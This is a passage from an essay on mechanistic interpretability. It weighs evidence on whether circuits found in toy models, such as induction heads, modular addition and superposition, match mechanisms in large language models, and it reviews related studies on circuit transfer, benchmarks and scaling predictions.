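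A second example shows that the easier test can be misleading. After "< u , v", the model predicts a closing angle bracket with probability 0.547. Removing the relevant layer 1 attention outputs from the full model cut this to 0.015, but removing them from a 158-subcomponent circuit, with everything else switched off, left the probability at almost 1.

Braun and colleagues think that most methods for finding circuits share this weakness. The worry seems fair for circuits found by searching for the smallest set of components that gives the right answer, including Drori's. A researcher involved in parameter decomposition made the same point in a comment on Drori's post, arguing that with enough components to choose from, one can switch off sets that happen to cancel out in just the right way.

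But 150 isn't necessarily the right number either. An optimiser can exploit random interference between parts of the network that normally do nothing, which would make irrelevant subcomponents look essential. Even with all 150 in place, the optimiser lowered the probability of "her" to 0.443, so something relevant is probably missing. For the decomposition as a whole, longer searches found combinations of supposedly removable subcomponents that completely changed the model's output. Braun and colleagues don't have a principled way to decide how well a good decomposition should resist such searches.

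A toy model built from the six subcomponents would give the right pronoun, but it would poorly predict what happens when training or an intervention changes the rest of the network. A model built from all 150 would be more useful but much harder to understand.

### Mechanisms that cross attention heads

Most of the attention subcomponents that Braun and colleagues examined in layer 1 span several heads. One pair, which acts across several heads, makes the model attend to recent tokens. Removing one member of the pair reduced this attention much more than removing other subcomponents did. Studies that count heads may therefore split one mechanism into several, or count a head as one component when it takes part in many.

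Both members of this pair matter at more than 96% of tokens. A comment on *Linkpost interpreting language model parameters*, the forum post announcing the work, suggests that the method would have trouble separating two circuits in the same layer if the model used both at every token. The method's counts are therefore least reliable for the most general mechanisms.

The method has so far worked on small models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reports that the method's predecessor recovered known mechanisms in toy models, a useful check that isn't available for a language model. The 67-million-weight model is about half the size of GPT-2 small. The researchers wrote in their announcement, narrated by LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), that the approach is now more or less ready for models people care about. Tests on larger models will show whether a prediction like "her" still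 takes about 150 subcomponents or many more.

### Editing one subcomponent

If subcomponents correspond to real parts of the model's computation, changing one should have a predictable effect. Braun and colleagues tested this on a subcomponent that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced the vector it writes with one that promotes the letter "o", so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face.

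The edit worked and had limited effects on other text. For comparison, the researchers trained low-rank adapters to do the same thing. An adapter trained on 947 examples did better than the manual edit, both at producing the "o" and at leaving other text alone. An adapter trained on only ten examples disturbed the words around an emoticon less than the manual edit did, but disturbed unrelated text more. The researchers chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents just for them, so the experiment shows that such subcomponents exist but not how common they are.

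## Mechanisms compared between toy models and large ones

Premise 3 of the toy-model argument is that a small network trained on a suitable task learns the same mechanism as a large model. The most direct test is to work out a mechanism in a small network and then look for it in large ones. Researchers have done this for copying repeated text, addition and superposition. The copying mechanism matches what they found in large models best, and the addition mechanism matches only in part. Researchers still dispute the extent of superposition in large models.

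### Induction heads

In 2021, researchers at Anthropic found that transformers with two layers of attention and no MLP layers learn to continue repeated text. Given A B, some other tokens and then A again, they predict B. GPT-2 small uses heads of the same kind to notice that "John" is a repeat in the indirect-object task. On the made-up text "cup lamp river door cup", the algorithm needs two heads:

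1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it. At "lamp", it adds the information that the preceding token was "cup".
2. In the second layer, an induction head at the final "cup" looks for a position whose preceding token was "cup". It finds "lamp", copies it to the output and raises its logit.

The second head uses the first head's output, so a network with a single attention layer can't implement this algorithm. Its heads can only compare the final "cup" with the earlier tokens themselves, which matches the first "cup", not the word after it. The algorithm doesn't depend on which tokens are involved, so it also works on random sequences that never occurred in training.

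In 2022, Olsson and colleagues looked for induction heads in 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion weights. In models with more than one layer, the heads appeared during a short stage early in training, when the models also became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. The researchers also changed the architecture so that a head could match on the previous token directly, which normally takes two layers. One-layer models with this change went through the same stage, which is good evidence that the heads cause the improvement in small models.

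For large models, the main evidence was that the two changes happened at the same time. Olsson and colleagues ablated heads only in small models, so something else that forms at the same stage could explain part of the improvement in larger ones. Later experiments have provided some of the missing evidence. Makou and colleagues found previous-token heads paired with induction heads in circuits from Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights. Models across a wide range of sizes therefore seem to copy repeated text in much the same way.

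The broader claim that induction heads explain most of a model's ability to learn from its prompt has held up less well. In 2025, Yin and Steinhardt compared them with function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate, such as translating into French. Across 12 language models, ablating function-vector heads impaired learning from examples more than ablating induction heads did, especially in the larger models. Many of the function-vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training. A two-layer network is a reasonable toy model of copying, but using it to predict how a large model learns a new task from examples would probably mean studying the wrong heads.

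### Adding numbers as angles

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. The network learned to represent numbers as angles and to add the angles.

A clock face, which is addition modulo 12, shows how this works. Each hour is 30°. To add 9 and 5, the network would do the following:

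1. It represents 9 as 270° and 5 as 150° by storing the cosine and sine of each angle. These are 0 and −1 for 9, and −0.87 and 0.5 for 5.
2. It multiplies these values to get the cosine and sine of the combined angle. The cosine is cos x cos y − sin x sin y = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5. A similar formula gives a sine of 0.87. Together they identify 60°, which is the same direction as 270° + 150° = 420°.
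3. It scores each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and 60°. The answer 2 is at 60°, so it gets the highest possible score, 1.

The network never has to subtract 12, because a full turn brings the angle back to where it started.

With only one circle, the wrong answers 1 and 3 score 0.87, which is uncomfortably close to 1. Modulo 113, the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998. The network solves this by using several frequencies at once. In the clock example, a second circle could give each hour 150° instead of 30°, so that the numbers go around five times as fast. Adding the two scores separates the right answer from its neighbours:

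| Possible answer | First circle | Second circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 or 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 or 10 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 7 or 9 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer's lead grows from 0.13 to 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied in most detail used five frequencies. The researchers could trace most of the steps in its weights, and removing those five frequencies destroyed its performance.

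Even so, another small network trained on the same problems may learn a different method. Later in 2023, Zhong and colleagues found networks that take the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. For 9 and 5, the midpoint lies at 210°, and doubling this angle gives 420° again. This fails when the numbers are opposite each other, like 9 and 3, because the midpoint is the centre of the circle and has no direction. The network then needs another frequency at which the two numbers aren't opposite. Small changes to the design or the starting weights determined which method a network learned, and some networks used several methods in parallel. If toy networks can differ this much, a large model can't be expected to match all of them.

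### Addition in language models

Language models learn ordinary addition, which has no wrap-around, from text. Some studies have found that they add using angles, and others that they use large collections of simple rules.

The evidence for angles includes a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on addition. The model's MLP layers mainly estimated the rough size of the answer, while its attention layers mainly worked out remainders, such as whether the answer was odd or even. In 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark examined three models with 6 to 8 billion weights. They could describe each model's representation of a number as a helix, combining circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers with a straight line for the number's size. Patching experiments showed that the models use this structure when they add.

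Some of the evidence for simple rules comes from the same models. Nikankin and colleagues found in 2024 that addition depended on neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as an answer between 150 and 180. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough, or thousands across a model's later layers. No neuron does the addition alone, and the model gives the right answer because many of these neurons each make it more likely. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues found something similar when Claude added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the size of the answer, and another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. If the estimate is between 88 and 97, the only possible answer ending in 5 is 95.

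The two descriptions are partly compatible, because a signal that repeats every ten numbers and peaks at 5, 15 and 25 is both a cosine and a rule for numbers ending in 5. How the model computes that signal remains open. If it multiplies cosines and sines, one mechanism handles every pair of digits, and damage to it should affect them all. If it has a separate rule for adding 6 and 9, damage to that rule should spoil 36 + 59 and 16 + 29 but not 35 + 58. Kantamneni and Tegmark did not work out how individual neurons combine the angles, so their results don't rule out a collection of rules at that level.

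The toy network was therefore a good guide to how language models represent numbers, but a less certain guide to how they add them. Nor could anyone have predicted from it the periods of the circles that language models use. Periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 suit numbers written in decimal, whereas the toy network's five frequencies had no connection to how people write numbers.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a model on addition from scratch. It learned to estimate the size of the answer but not to use the faster-repeating signals, and it was less accurate. Starting it with the number vectors from a pretrained model fixed both problems. Training on language evidently supplied something that training on addition alone did not, much as the networks of Michaud and colleagues needed simple problems before they could learn a combined one. A small network trained only on the target task can miss part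 of the large model's mechanism even when the two share a design.

### How a network can store more features than dimensions

Superposition differs from the other two cases because it concerns how a network stores information in general, not how it does one task. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues built a toy network that has to squeeze a list of features through a layer with fewer dimensions and then recover the list. If x is the list, W a matrix of weights and b a vector of constants, then

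h = Wx

output = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here h is the squeezed version, Wᵀ is the same matrix with its rows and columns swapped, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero.

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. The network can store h = x₁ − x₂ and recover the first feature from positive values of h and the second from negative ones. If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0, then h is 0.8 and the output is (0.8, 0), which is correct. If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0.6, then h is 0.2 and the output is (0.2, 0), so both values are wrong.

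How well two features can share one dimension depends on how rare they are. If each feature is present on 5% of inputs, independently of the other, both are present on only 0.25%. A network that stored only the first feature would lose the second on 5% of inputs, 20 times as often. As the features become more common, they occur together more often, and past a certain point the trained network represents only one of them.

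A model with more dimensions has much more room for features. The residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, and two random directions in it typically overlap by about 1/64. If 100 features with random directions are present at once, each with strength 1, they disturb the reading of another feature by about 0.16. With 1,000 present, the disturbance is about 0.5. The stream could therefore hold far more than 4,096 features, provided that few of them are present at any one token.

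The toy model shows that training can produce superposition when features are rare. Its creators acknowledged that this doesn't establish that language models use superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a forum post, quotes them explaining that the best validation available was whether the toy model's predictions fit what researchers had seen of polysemantic neurons, which respond to apparently unrelated things. Cammarata argued in October 2026 that researchers had misread the best-known examples of these neurons.

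### Was the evidence for superposition misread?

The examples came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to a news report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share.

Another example was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. They took this to be superposition, with the network storing "car" across the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. This is a strong objection, because storing a feature is useful only if something retrieves it.

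Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural changes that help deep layers learn. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the original network were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were in the retrained network, which had the same size and training data. He attributes most of the remaining oddities to neurons that extend their role step by step. One neuron first detected "iy", then grew to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

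Cammarata trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks pack unrelated features together when they run out of neurons, the smaller versions should have had more mixed neurons. Instead, he found that their neurons covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. This counts against the simplest reading of the toy model, in which all features are independent. But kinds of car have a lot in common. When Elhage and colleagues gave their toy network features that tend to occur together, it sometimes merged them into one direction. The toy model is therefore compatible with Cammarata's result, though it didn't predict that result for InceptionV1.

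The evidence from language models also favours readable neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Tigges and colleagues had research agents write short descriptions of neurons. Another model could use a description to tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage, but the comparison passages were random text, most of which presumably had nothing to do with the neuron. In a harder test, they ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description, which undid 73% of the recoverable damage. Some neurons, however, were polysemantic.

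Defenders of superposition can accept much of this. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites Neel Nanda's glossary for the point that superposition in neurons implies polysemantic neurons, but not the reverse. A network could mix features across its neurons without having more features than neurons. Finding that examples of polysemantic neurons were misread therefore removes one reason to believe in superposition but doesn't rule it out.

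Superposition could be in the residual stream rather than in the neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this, at least in well-trained models that are close to full capacity, because the stream has a greater need for compression and superposition everywhere would create too much interference. She also cites a parameter decomposition by Braun and colleagues, which found fewer MLP subcomponents in use than the model has MLP neurons. This result comes from only one model, with 67 million weights, but it is what one would expect if there were no superposition in its MLP neurons.

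None of the neuron results tests this possibility directly. A neuron could have one clear function and still write its result in a direction that overlaps with hundreds of others in the residual stream. The vocabulary size isn't conclusive either. Llama 3.1 8B has about 128,000 tokens and only 4,096 dimensions, so the tokens' vectors must overlap, but they could all be combinations of a few thousand features.

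Other researchers doubt that the findings change much in practice. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. It also cites Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who thinks the field can explain under 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. Interpreting one neuron is also only a small step towards understanding a behaviour that depends on thousands. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test the claim that 90% of neurons have one main function.

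Linsefors's position seems to fit the evidence so far best, and it would make the toy model more useful than Cammarata suggests. The toy model's squeezed layer is a set of coordinates with no neurons, so it resembles the residual stream more than an MLP layer. Researchers who used the toy model to explain confusing neurons may have been applying it to the wrong part of the transformer.

### The same task at different sizes

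A toy model is an extreme case of a small model, so comparisons between language models of different sizes are also evidence about whether mechanisms carry over from toy models to large ones. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* traced circuits for several simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. Models of different sizes learned the tasks after training on similar amounts of text, and they used similar types of components. The attention heads involved sometimes changed during training, but their replacements performed the same functions, so the algorithm stayed the same. Larger models tended to have larger circuits.

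These results support using a small language model to identify the algorithm a larger one uses. They give less support to using a toy model to predict how many components the larger model needs to implement that algorithm. Even the smallest model learned from the same varied text as the largest, unlike a network trained on a synthetic task.

In 2023, Lieberum and colleagues studied how a much larger model, DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, answers multiple-choice questions. Standard methods such as activation patching worked at this size, and the researchers sorted the heads and MLP layers that produce the answer letter into types. One type of head attends to the right answer's letter and copies it. When the options were labelled A to D, these heads seemed partly to track each option's position in the list. When the labels were random letters, this explained only part of what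 the heads did.

In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tried to predict a larger model's circuit from a smaller one's. They scored the importance of each of the 528 heads and MLP layers in a Llama 3 model with 1 billion weights, then used a matrix to convert these scores into scores for the 700 heads and MLP layers in the 3-billion-weight model. They trained the matrix on five tasks and tested it on a sixth.

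To train the matrix, they ran the larger model on an altered prompt and restored its activations from the original prompt in proportion to the predicted scores. A good matrix restores the original predictions while keeping the scores low overall. The restored activations come from a run of the whole model, so this is sufficiency in the weaker sense.

The table shows each circuit's average faithfulness over many circuit sizes. "Direct" means the researchers scored the larger model's components directly, and "scrambled" means they shuffled the smaller model's scores before converting them. A random matrix scored 0.25 on every task.

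| Task | Direct | Transferred | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Multiple choice | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Addition | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Subtraction | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Science questions, easy | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Science questions, hard | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

Transferred circuits did better on average than direct ones (0.44 to 0.38), but the whole difference comes from arithmetic, where direct scoring did about as badly as a random matrix. The comparison with scrambled scores is more informative, because the matrix learns from the larger model and could learn which components are important for most tasks without using the smaller model. This may explain much of the result for easy science questions, where scrambled scores reached 0.40. For multiple choice and subtraction, the smaller model's circuit clearly helped.

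Transfer gave almost no benefit on the indirect-object task, which has the best-understood circuit of the six. Shao and colleagues also found that transfer was weaker between models further apart in size, and much weaker in the Qwen2.5 family. Components that match well in importance don't necessarily do the same thing. The two Llama models differ only threefold in size, while a toy model can be thousands of times smaller than its target.

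### Does architecture matter more than size?

Venkatesh (2026) argues in *Architecture, Not Scale* that how concentrated a circuit is depends more on the design of the model's attention than on the model's size. If so, a toy model with the wrong kind of attention could be misleading even if it had the right task and the right number of components.

In an attention head, the query at the current position specifies what information to look for, the keys describe what each earlier position contains, and the values are what the head copies. Every head in the Pythia models has its own keys and values, but in the Qwen2.5 models, groups of six or seven heads share one set, which saves memory. Most current large models do something similar.

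Venkatesh ablated heads one after another, starting with the highest-ranked, and counted how many it took to do 80% of the possible damage to each task. The two columns for facts cover the facts each model knew and the facts that all models in its family knew.

| Model | Heads | Induction | Indirect object | Own facts | Shared facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 144 | more than 20 | 5 | 135 | 135 |
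| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 22 | 2 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 28 | 3 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 336 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The induction results seem to support the argument best. The two larger Pythia models needed 22 and 28 ablations (5.7% and 2.7% of their heads), while the Qwen2.5 models needed between two and six (0.6% to 1.8%). Within Pythia, the number of ablations rises with model size and the share of heads falls, as it does for neurons.

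But one ablation may affect more heads in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia. Venkatesh notes that ablating one shared set of keys and values disrupts every head that uses it. The top-ranked heads for facts in the three Qwen2.5 models are numbers 7, 6 and 0 in their layers, counting from zero. Each is the first head in a group that shares keys and values, which would happen by chance only about once in 300 times. If each ablation removed a whole group, this pattern would be expected, because all the heads in the group would have the same score and the first would be listed. Six ablations could then affect as many as 36 heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B, more than the 22 in Pythia-1.4B. The Qwen2.5 circuits might therefore seem more concentrated only because each ablation affects more heads.

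Venkatesh acknowledges that the families differ in training data, tokenizers and training methods as well as in shared keys and values, and that only matched models could isolate the effect of attention. Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens and Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion, 60 times as many. On the prompts for facts, Pythia completed sentences and Qwen2.5 answered questions. With three models in each family, any of these differences could explain the pattern.

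The Pythia results are less uniform than the argument requires. Venkatesh writes that the Pythia models needed between 4 and 135 ablations across the tasks, but one needed only 2 and another only 3 for the indirect-object task. For facts that each model knew, the number of ablations needed fell from 135 to 4 as the models grew, so the largest Pythia model was nearly as concentrated as Qwen2.5. Removing 135 heads, which is 94% of those in the smallest model, would probably break it regardless of the order, so the ranking may have failed to find the important ones.

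Some of the tests may not have measured the intended ability. Pythia-160M predicted repeated sequences far worse than random guessing would, and Venkatesh concludes that it has no measurable induction circuit. But one of its heads gave 67% of its attention to the right position, and Makou and colleagues found circuits for repeated sequences in a Pythia model less than half its size, so a problem with the test seems more likely than a missing circuit. On the indirect-object sentences, the Pythia models favoured the right name by odds of less than 2 to 1, compared with about 35 to 1 for GPT-2 small on similar sentences. The circuit behind such a weak preference may not be the one that a capable model uses.

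Venkatesh also claims that factual recall in Qwen2.5 changes abruptly between 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. He or she writes in one sentence that the 0.5B model needed eight ablations, but another sentence and the table of results give the number as one. If the table is right, the number of ablations needed did not change. Removing all the heads in the first layer cut accuracy by 36% in the smallest model and by over 90% in the other two. The location of the most important head therefore seems to differ, though three sizes are too few to show an abrupt change.

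The location of the heads in the first layer raises a more serious doubt about specialisation. In both of the larger Qwen2.5 models, the most important heads for facts and for indirect objects are in that layer. All later layers build on its output, so everything the model does may depend on a head there, as with the keystone neurons and super weights. Venkatesh found that ablating a random head in a middle layer did no harm, but showing that only these tasks need the chosen head would also require ablating it and testing the model on unrelated text.

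Losing a first-layer head could also do more harm in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia because of how attention and the MLP are arranged within each layer, a difference unrelated to shared keys and values. In Pythia, the two run in parallel on the same input. Qwen2.5 runs the MLP after attention, on an input that includes the attention heads' output, so damage to the first-layer heads immediately affects the first MLP.

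Small networks could help separate these explanations. Researchers could train pairs of networks on repeated sequences, using the same data and starting weights where possible, but give only one network in each pair shared keys and values. They would then ablate individual heads in both, leaving the rest of each group working, and check the damage on a second task. If the networks with sharing still depended on fewer heads, researchers could then convert a trained language model to shared keys and values, which takes much less computation than training a new one, and repeat the test.

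## When results from a stand-in model carry over

How thoroughly researchers must check a stand-in's results against a full-sized language model depends on how they plan to use the results. The stand-in can be a toy model or a model organism, which is a language model trained to show a chosen behaviour.

### Arguments for toy models

Neel Nanda trained and released twelve toy language models with one to four layers. Like larger models, they learn from ordinary text and code. In 2022 he gave two reasons for studying such models. First, some of their circuits recur in larger models, and induction heads are his main example. Second, by studying them, researchers learn to reverse-engineer a transformer and to treat the residual stream as its central object.

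Nanda was less confident about the lessons on method, because some techniques that work well in toy models work less well in larger ones. Depth is probably one cause. In a one-layer model, each neuron adds its output directly to the logits and no later layer reads it, so a researcher can see the neuron's whole effect, and self-repair can't happen. Nanda guessed that enough carries over to justify a lot of exploration, as long as researchers also test how much carries over.

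These models are simple networks trained on realistic data, whereas the networks that learned addition modulo 113 had simple data as well. In *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?*, Ziming Liu treats network and data as separate choices, and recommends moving from a toy model to a real one by changing one feature at a time. This answers the common criticism that a result may hold in a toy model but fail in a real one, or hold in both for different reasons. If the two models behave differently, the behaviour must change at some step between them, which researchers can then examine.

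Liu gives the example of a student who saw an effect in an image generator and reproduced it in a small network with two-dimensional data. The student couldn't tell whether the mechanism was the same in both, and a measure that worked in the small network didn't transfer to the image generator. Liu suggested keeping the full-sized network and simplifying only the data, to one picture from each of ten categories.

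For addition, researchers could start from the modulo 113 network, then drop the wrap-around, write the numbers in decimal, and finally mix in ordinary text, to see which step produces the periods that language models use. If two changes matter only in combination, researchers could wrongly credit the one they made last alone.

### What a narrow task leaves out

A large model uses the same components for many purposes, and a study of one task can miss most of those uses. An Anthropic researcher investigated how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic expressions. The researcher quickly found clear patterns, but the explanation did not hold on the full range of training text. Components that had seemed to do arithmetic also did other things there, often as their main function.

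Even a one-layer model can cause this kind of mistake. Suppose a model learns four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. To predict the last letter, it needs both of the first two. Two attention heads can do this. When the string starts with A, one head attends to the second letter and promotes T if it is C and F if it is D. When the string starts with B, that head attends to the B instead, and the other head determines the prediction. A researcher who tested only strings starting with A would conclude that C makes the model predict T, which is wrong for BCQF.

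Superposition would make it harder to carry results over. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) discuss connections that exist only because features overlap. If a neuron reads the direction for plural nouns with a weight of 1, and the direction for French text overlaps with it by 1/64, the neuron also reads French text with a weight of about 0.016. This connection does nothing on English prompts, so a study that used only English would miss it. Olah and his co-authors consider such weights a central issue in moving from explaining single examples to explaining how a model works in general.

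However, the objection doesn't depend on superposition. The neurons that language models need for computer code also help them with school maths, so a study of code alone would describe those neurons too narrowly.

It applies at least as much to studies of large models on narrow prompts. A toy model that has learned only one task has no other tasks to interfere with it, so an explanation of that task is more likely to be true of the whole network. The Anthropic researcher leaned towards toy models for this reason, but acknowledged that their circuits may not resemble a large model's.

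### Five ways for mechanisms to match

To claim that a circuit carries over, researchers have to decide what would count as the same circuit in another model. They can't rely on head numbers, since the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five kinds of correspondence:

- Functional: components in both models do the same job, wherever they are.
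- Positional: they are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth, such as halfway through the network.
- Developmental: they appear at a similar point in training, such as after two billion tokens.
- Relational: they interact with other components in the same way. For example, an induction head uses the output of a previous-token head.
- Configurational: they correspond to the same region or shape in the weights or activations. The circles on which both toy networks and language models place numbers are a plausible example.

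Trott thinks function is probably the only strict requirement and that matches on the other criteria add confidence. Induction heads match across models on function, development, relations and relative position. A toy model is less likely to match on all four, because a two-layer network has no equivalent of layer 20 and a network that learns a synthetic task is not trained on two billion tokens of English. Function, relations and geometry are fairer tests for a toy model.

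Trott tested timing and position on heads that attend to the previous token, using Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. There were nine models of each size, each trained from different random starting weights. At 16 points in training, Trott ran each model on ten English stories of about 1,000 words, measured the average share of attention that each head gave to the previous token, and tracked the highest average in each model.

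The heads appeared at about the same point in training across model sizes, but their layer varied. In all four sizes, strong attention to the previous token emerged at around step 1,000, after about two billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation in the highest scores. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier, and their highest scores rose faster and ended up higher. In the smallest models, the heads formed in either layer 3 or layer 4, and across sizes they tended only somewhat towards the middle layers.

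The learning curves of two models had an average correlation of 0.99 if the models were the same size and 0.95 if they weren't. These correlations are less impressive than they sound, because any two curves that start low, rise at about step 1,000 and level off will correlate strongly. The higher scores in larger models may also be partly due to their having more heads. The best of 384 heads in the largest model will tend to score higher than the best of 48 in the 70-million-weight model, even if typical heads in the two models score about the same.

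Trott measured only where the heads attend, not whether the models depend on those heads, and all 36 models learned from the same dataset. Attending to the previous token is also about as simple as a mechanism can be, and Trott chose it partly because if it didn't generalise, there would be little hope that complex circuits would.

Trott also considers the objection that automated tools may soon find the circuits in each new model directly, so researchers would not have to generalise from one model to another. Trott replies that they would still need a theory of which models are alike and why. They would also need to know whether the tools work, and toy models are often used to test this.

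### Testing a method against a known answer

Researchers use stand-in models to test methods, get ideas about mechanisms, and predict what a large model will do. To test a method, they need a network whose mechanism they know for certain. The network should also be realistic enough for the method to behave as it would on an ordinary model.

Transformers compiled from programs have a known mechanism, but most of their weights and activations are zero. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead trained 86 small transformers to follow known circuits, 85 from compiled programs and one a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. They assigned each step of a circuit to a component of the new network. During training, they replaced the component's activation with its value on another input, made the same replacement in the program, and penalised any difference between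 the two outputs.

An earlier version of this training did not stop unassigned components from affecting the output. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2 and the assigned component does this correctly, but two other components add x and −x. These cancel out, so the network's answers are right, and they stay right when researchers replace the assigned component's activation. But if x is 1 and a researcher gives the component that adds x its value for x = 4, the output rises from 5 to 8. Gupta and colleagues fixed this by also replacing the activations of unassigned components and penalising any effect on the output.

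The trained networks had weights much more like an ordinary network's than the compiled ones did. Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the trained networks to compare five automatic methods for finding circuits. A search that resamples one connection at a time did significantly better than a method that learns which components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison, based on circuits that researchers had found by hand, was inconclusive about which of these two methods was better. Ranking connections by a single gradient worked poorly, but ranking them by integrated gradients worked about as well as the search.

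Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on these networks won't work on the best language models, but that success on them doesn't guarantee it will. Even failure may be inconclusive, because the networks had very small gradients, which could have handicapped the gradient methods in a way that ordinary models wouldn't. The gradients were possibly small because training continued until the networks matched their programs perfectly. Each network also has only one circuit, so the benchmark can't show whether a method would find that circuit among thousands of others.

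### Suggesting a mechanism to look for

A toy model can be much less realistic if researchers only want a hypothesis from it, because they will test the hypothesis on the large model anyway. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, recommends taking an idea from a simple setting, working out its signature, and tailoring an experiment to that signature. The signature is a pattern that should appear in a modern model if the idea is right, along with the conditions under which the pattern should weaken or vanish. The experiment looks for the pattern while changing some things that should affect it and others that shouldn't.

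In theory, an infinitely wide network trains as if it were a linear function of its weights. If this is a useful guide to real networks, their predictions should stay close to those of a linear approximation early in training and then diverge, and wider networks should stay closer. Lee and colleagues tested image-recognition networks in 2019 and found this pattern.

The bracket circuit in OpenAI's sparse model could also supply a signature, the mistakes that averaging causes on long lists. Renaming the items should not affect these mistakes. But a model might also do worse on long lists just because they are long. To rule this out, researchers would have to alter the averaged signal directly and see whether the model changes its closing brackets.

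The main danger is that researchers find only what they learned to expect from the toy model. Someone looking for numbers represented as points on circles may find them and overlook a collection of simple rules that does the adding.

### Predicting what a large model will do

Prediction needs the strongest evidence, since its purpose is to avoid running the experiment on the large model. Loss is the best-studied case. If p is the number of weights and d the amount of training data, researchers usually fit a formula of the form

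loss = E + A/pᵃ + B/dᵇ

where E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. Many researchers had concluded that such formulas are unreliable for small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that they hold down to 4 million weights if researchers tune the training settings thoroughly. They fitted the formula to models with 4 million to 34 million weights and tested it on models with up to 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they couldn't fit a reliable formula. With 64 the pattern was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

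Small models need more tuning because fewer settings suit them. At 4 million weights, 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Ten random attempts would include at least one good setting about 56% of the time for the smaller model and 96% of the time for the larger. A toy model that behaves differently from a large model may just have had poor settings.

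Even well-tuned small models can give contradictory predictions about much larger ones. Lourie and colleagues compared transformers that normalise the residual stream before each layer reads it with transformers that normalise it after adding each layer's output. Normalising first worked better at the sizes they tested, and it is now standard. But when they allowed E to differ between the two designs, the formula predicted that normalising afterwards would eventually work better. When they required the same E for both, it predicted that normalising first would remain better. Both predictions came from the same runs, so the difference depended on an assumption about E that they couldn't test with small models.

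These experiments also kept the training data fixed. Lourie and colleagues rely on evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities, but this holds only for models trained on the same data. A toy model trained on a synthetic task differs in its data as well as its size, so this work gives little support for applying its results to a large model. Before trusting a toy model to predict, say, whether a change in training will remove a behaviour, researchers should check that similar predictions have come true at several sizes and from several sets of starting weights.

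Broad lessons may carry over more easily than numbers. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (De la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) tests three lessons about fine-tuning in new settings. One came from alignment training, where explaining the reason for a behaviour had helped models generalise it. De la Fuente and Conmy fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a full language model, to put final answers to maths questions in a box. The model then boxed only 10.3% of its answers to other kinds of question, compared with 94.5% when every training answer began with a sentence stating the rule.

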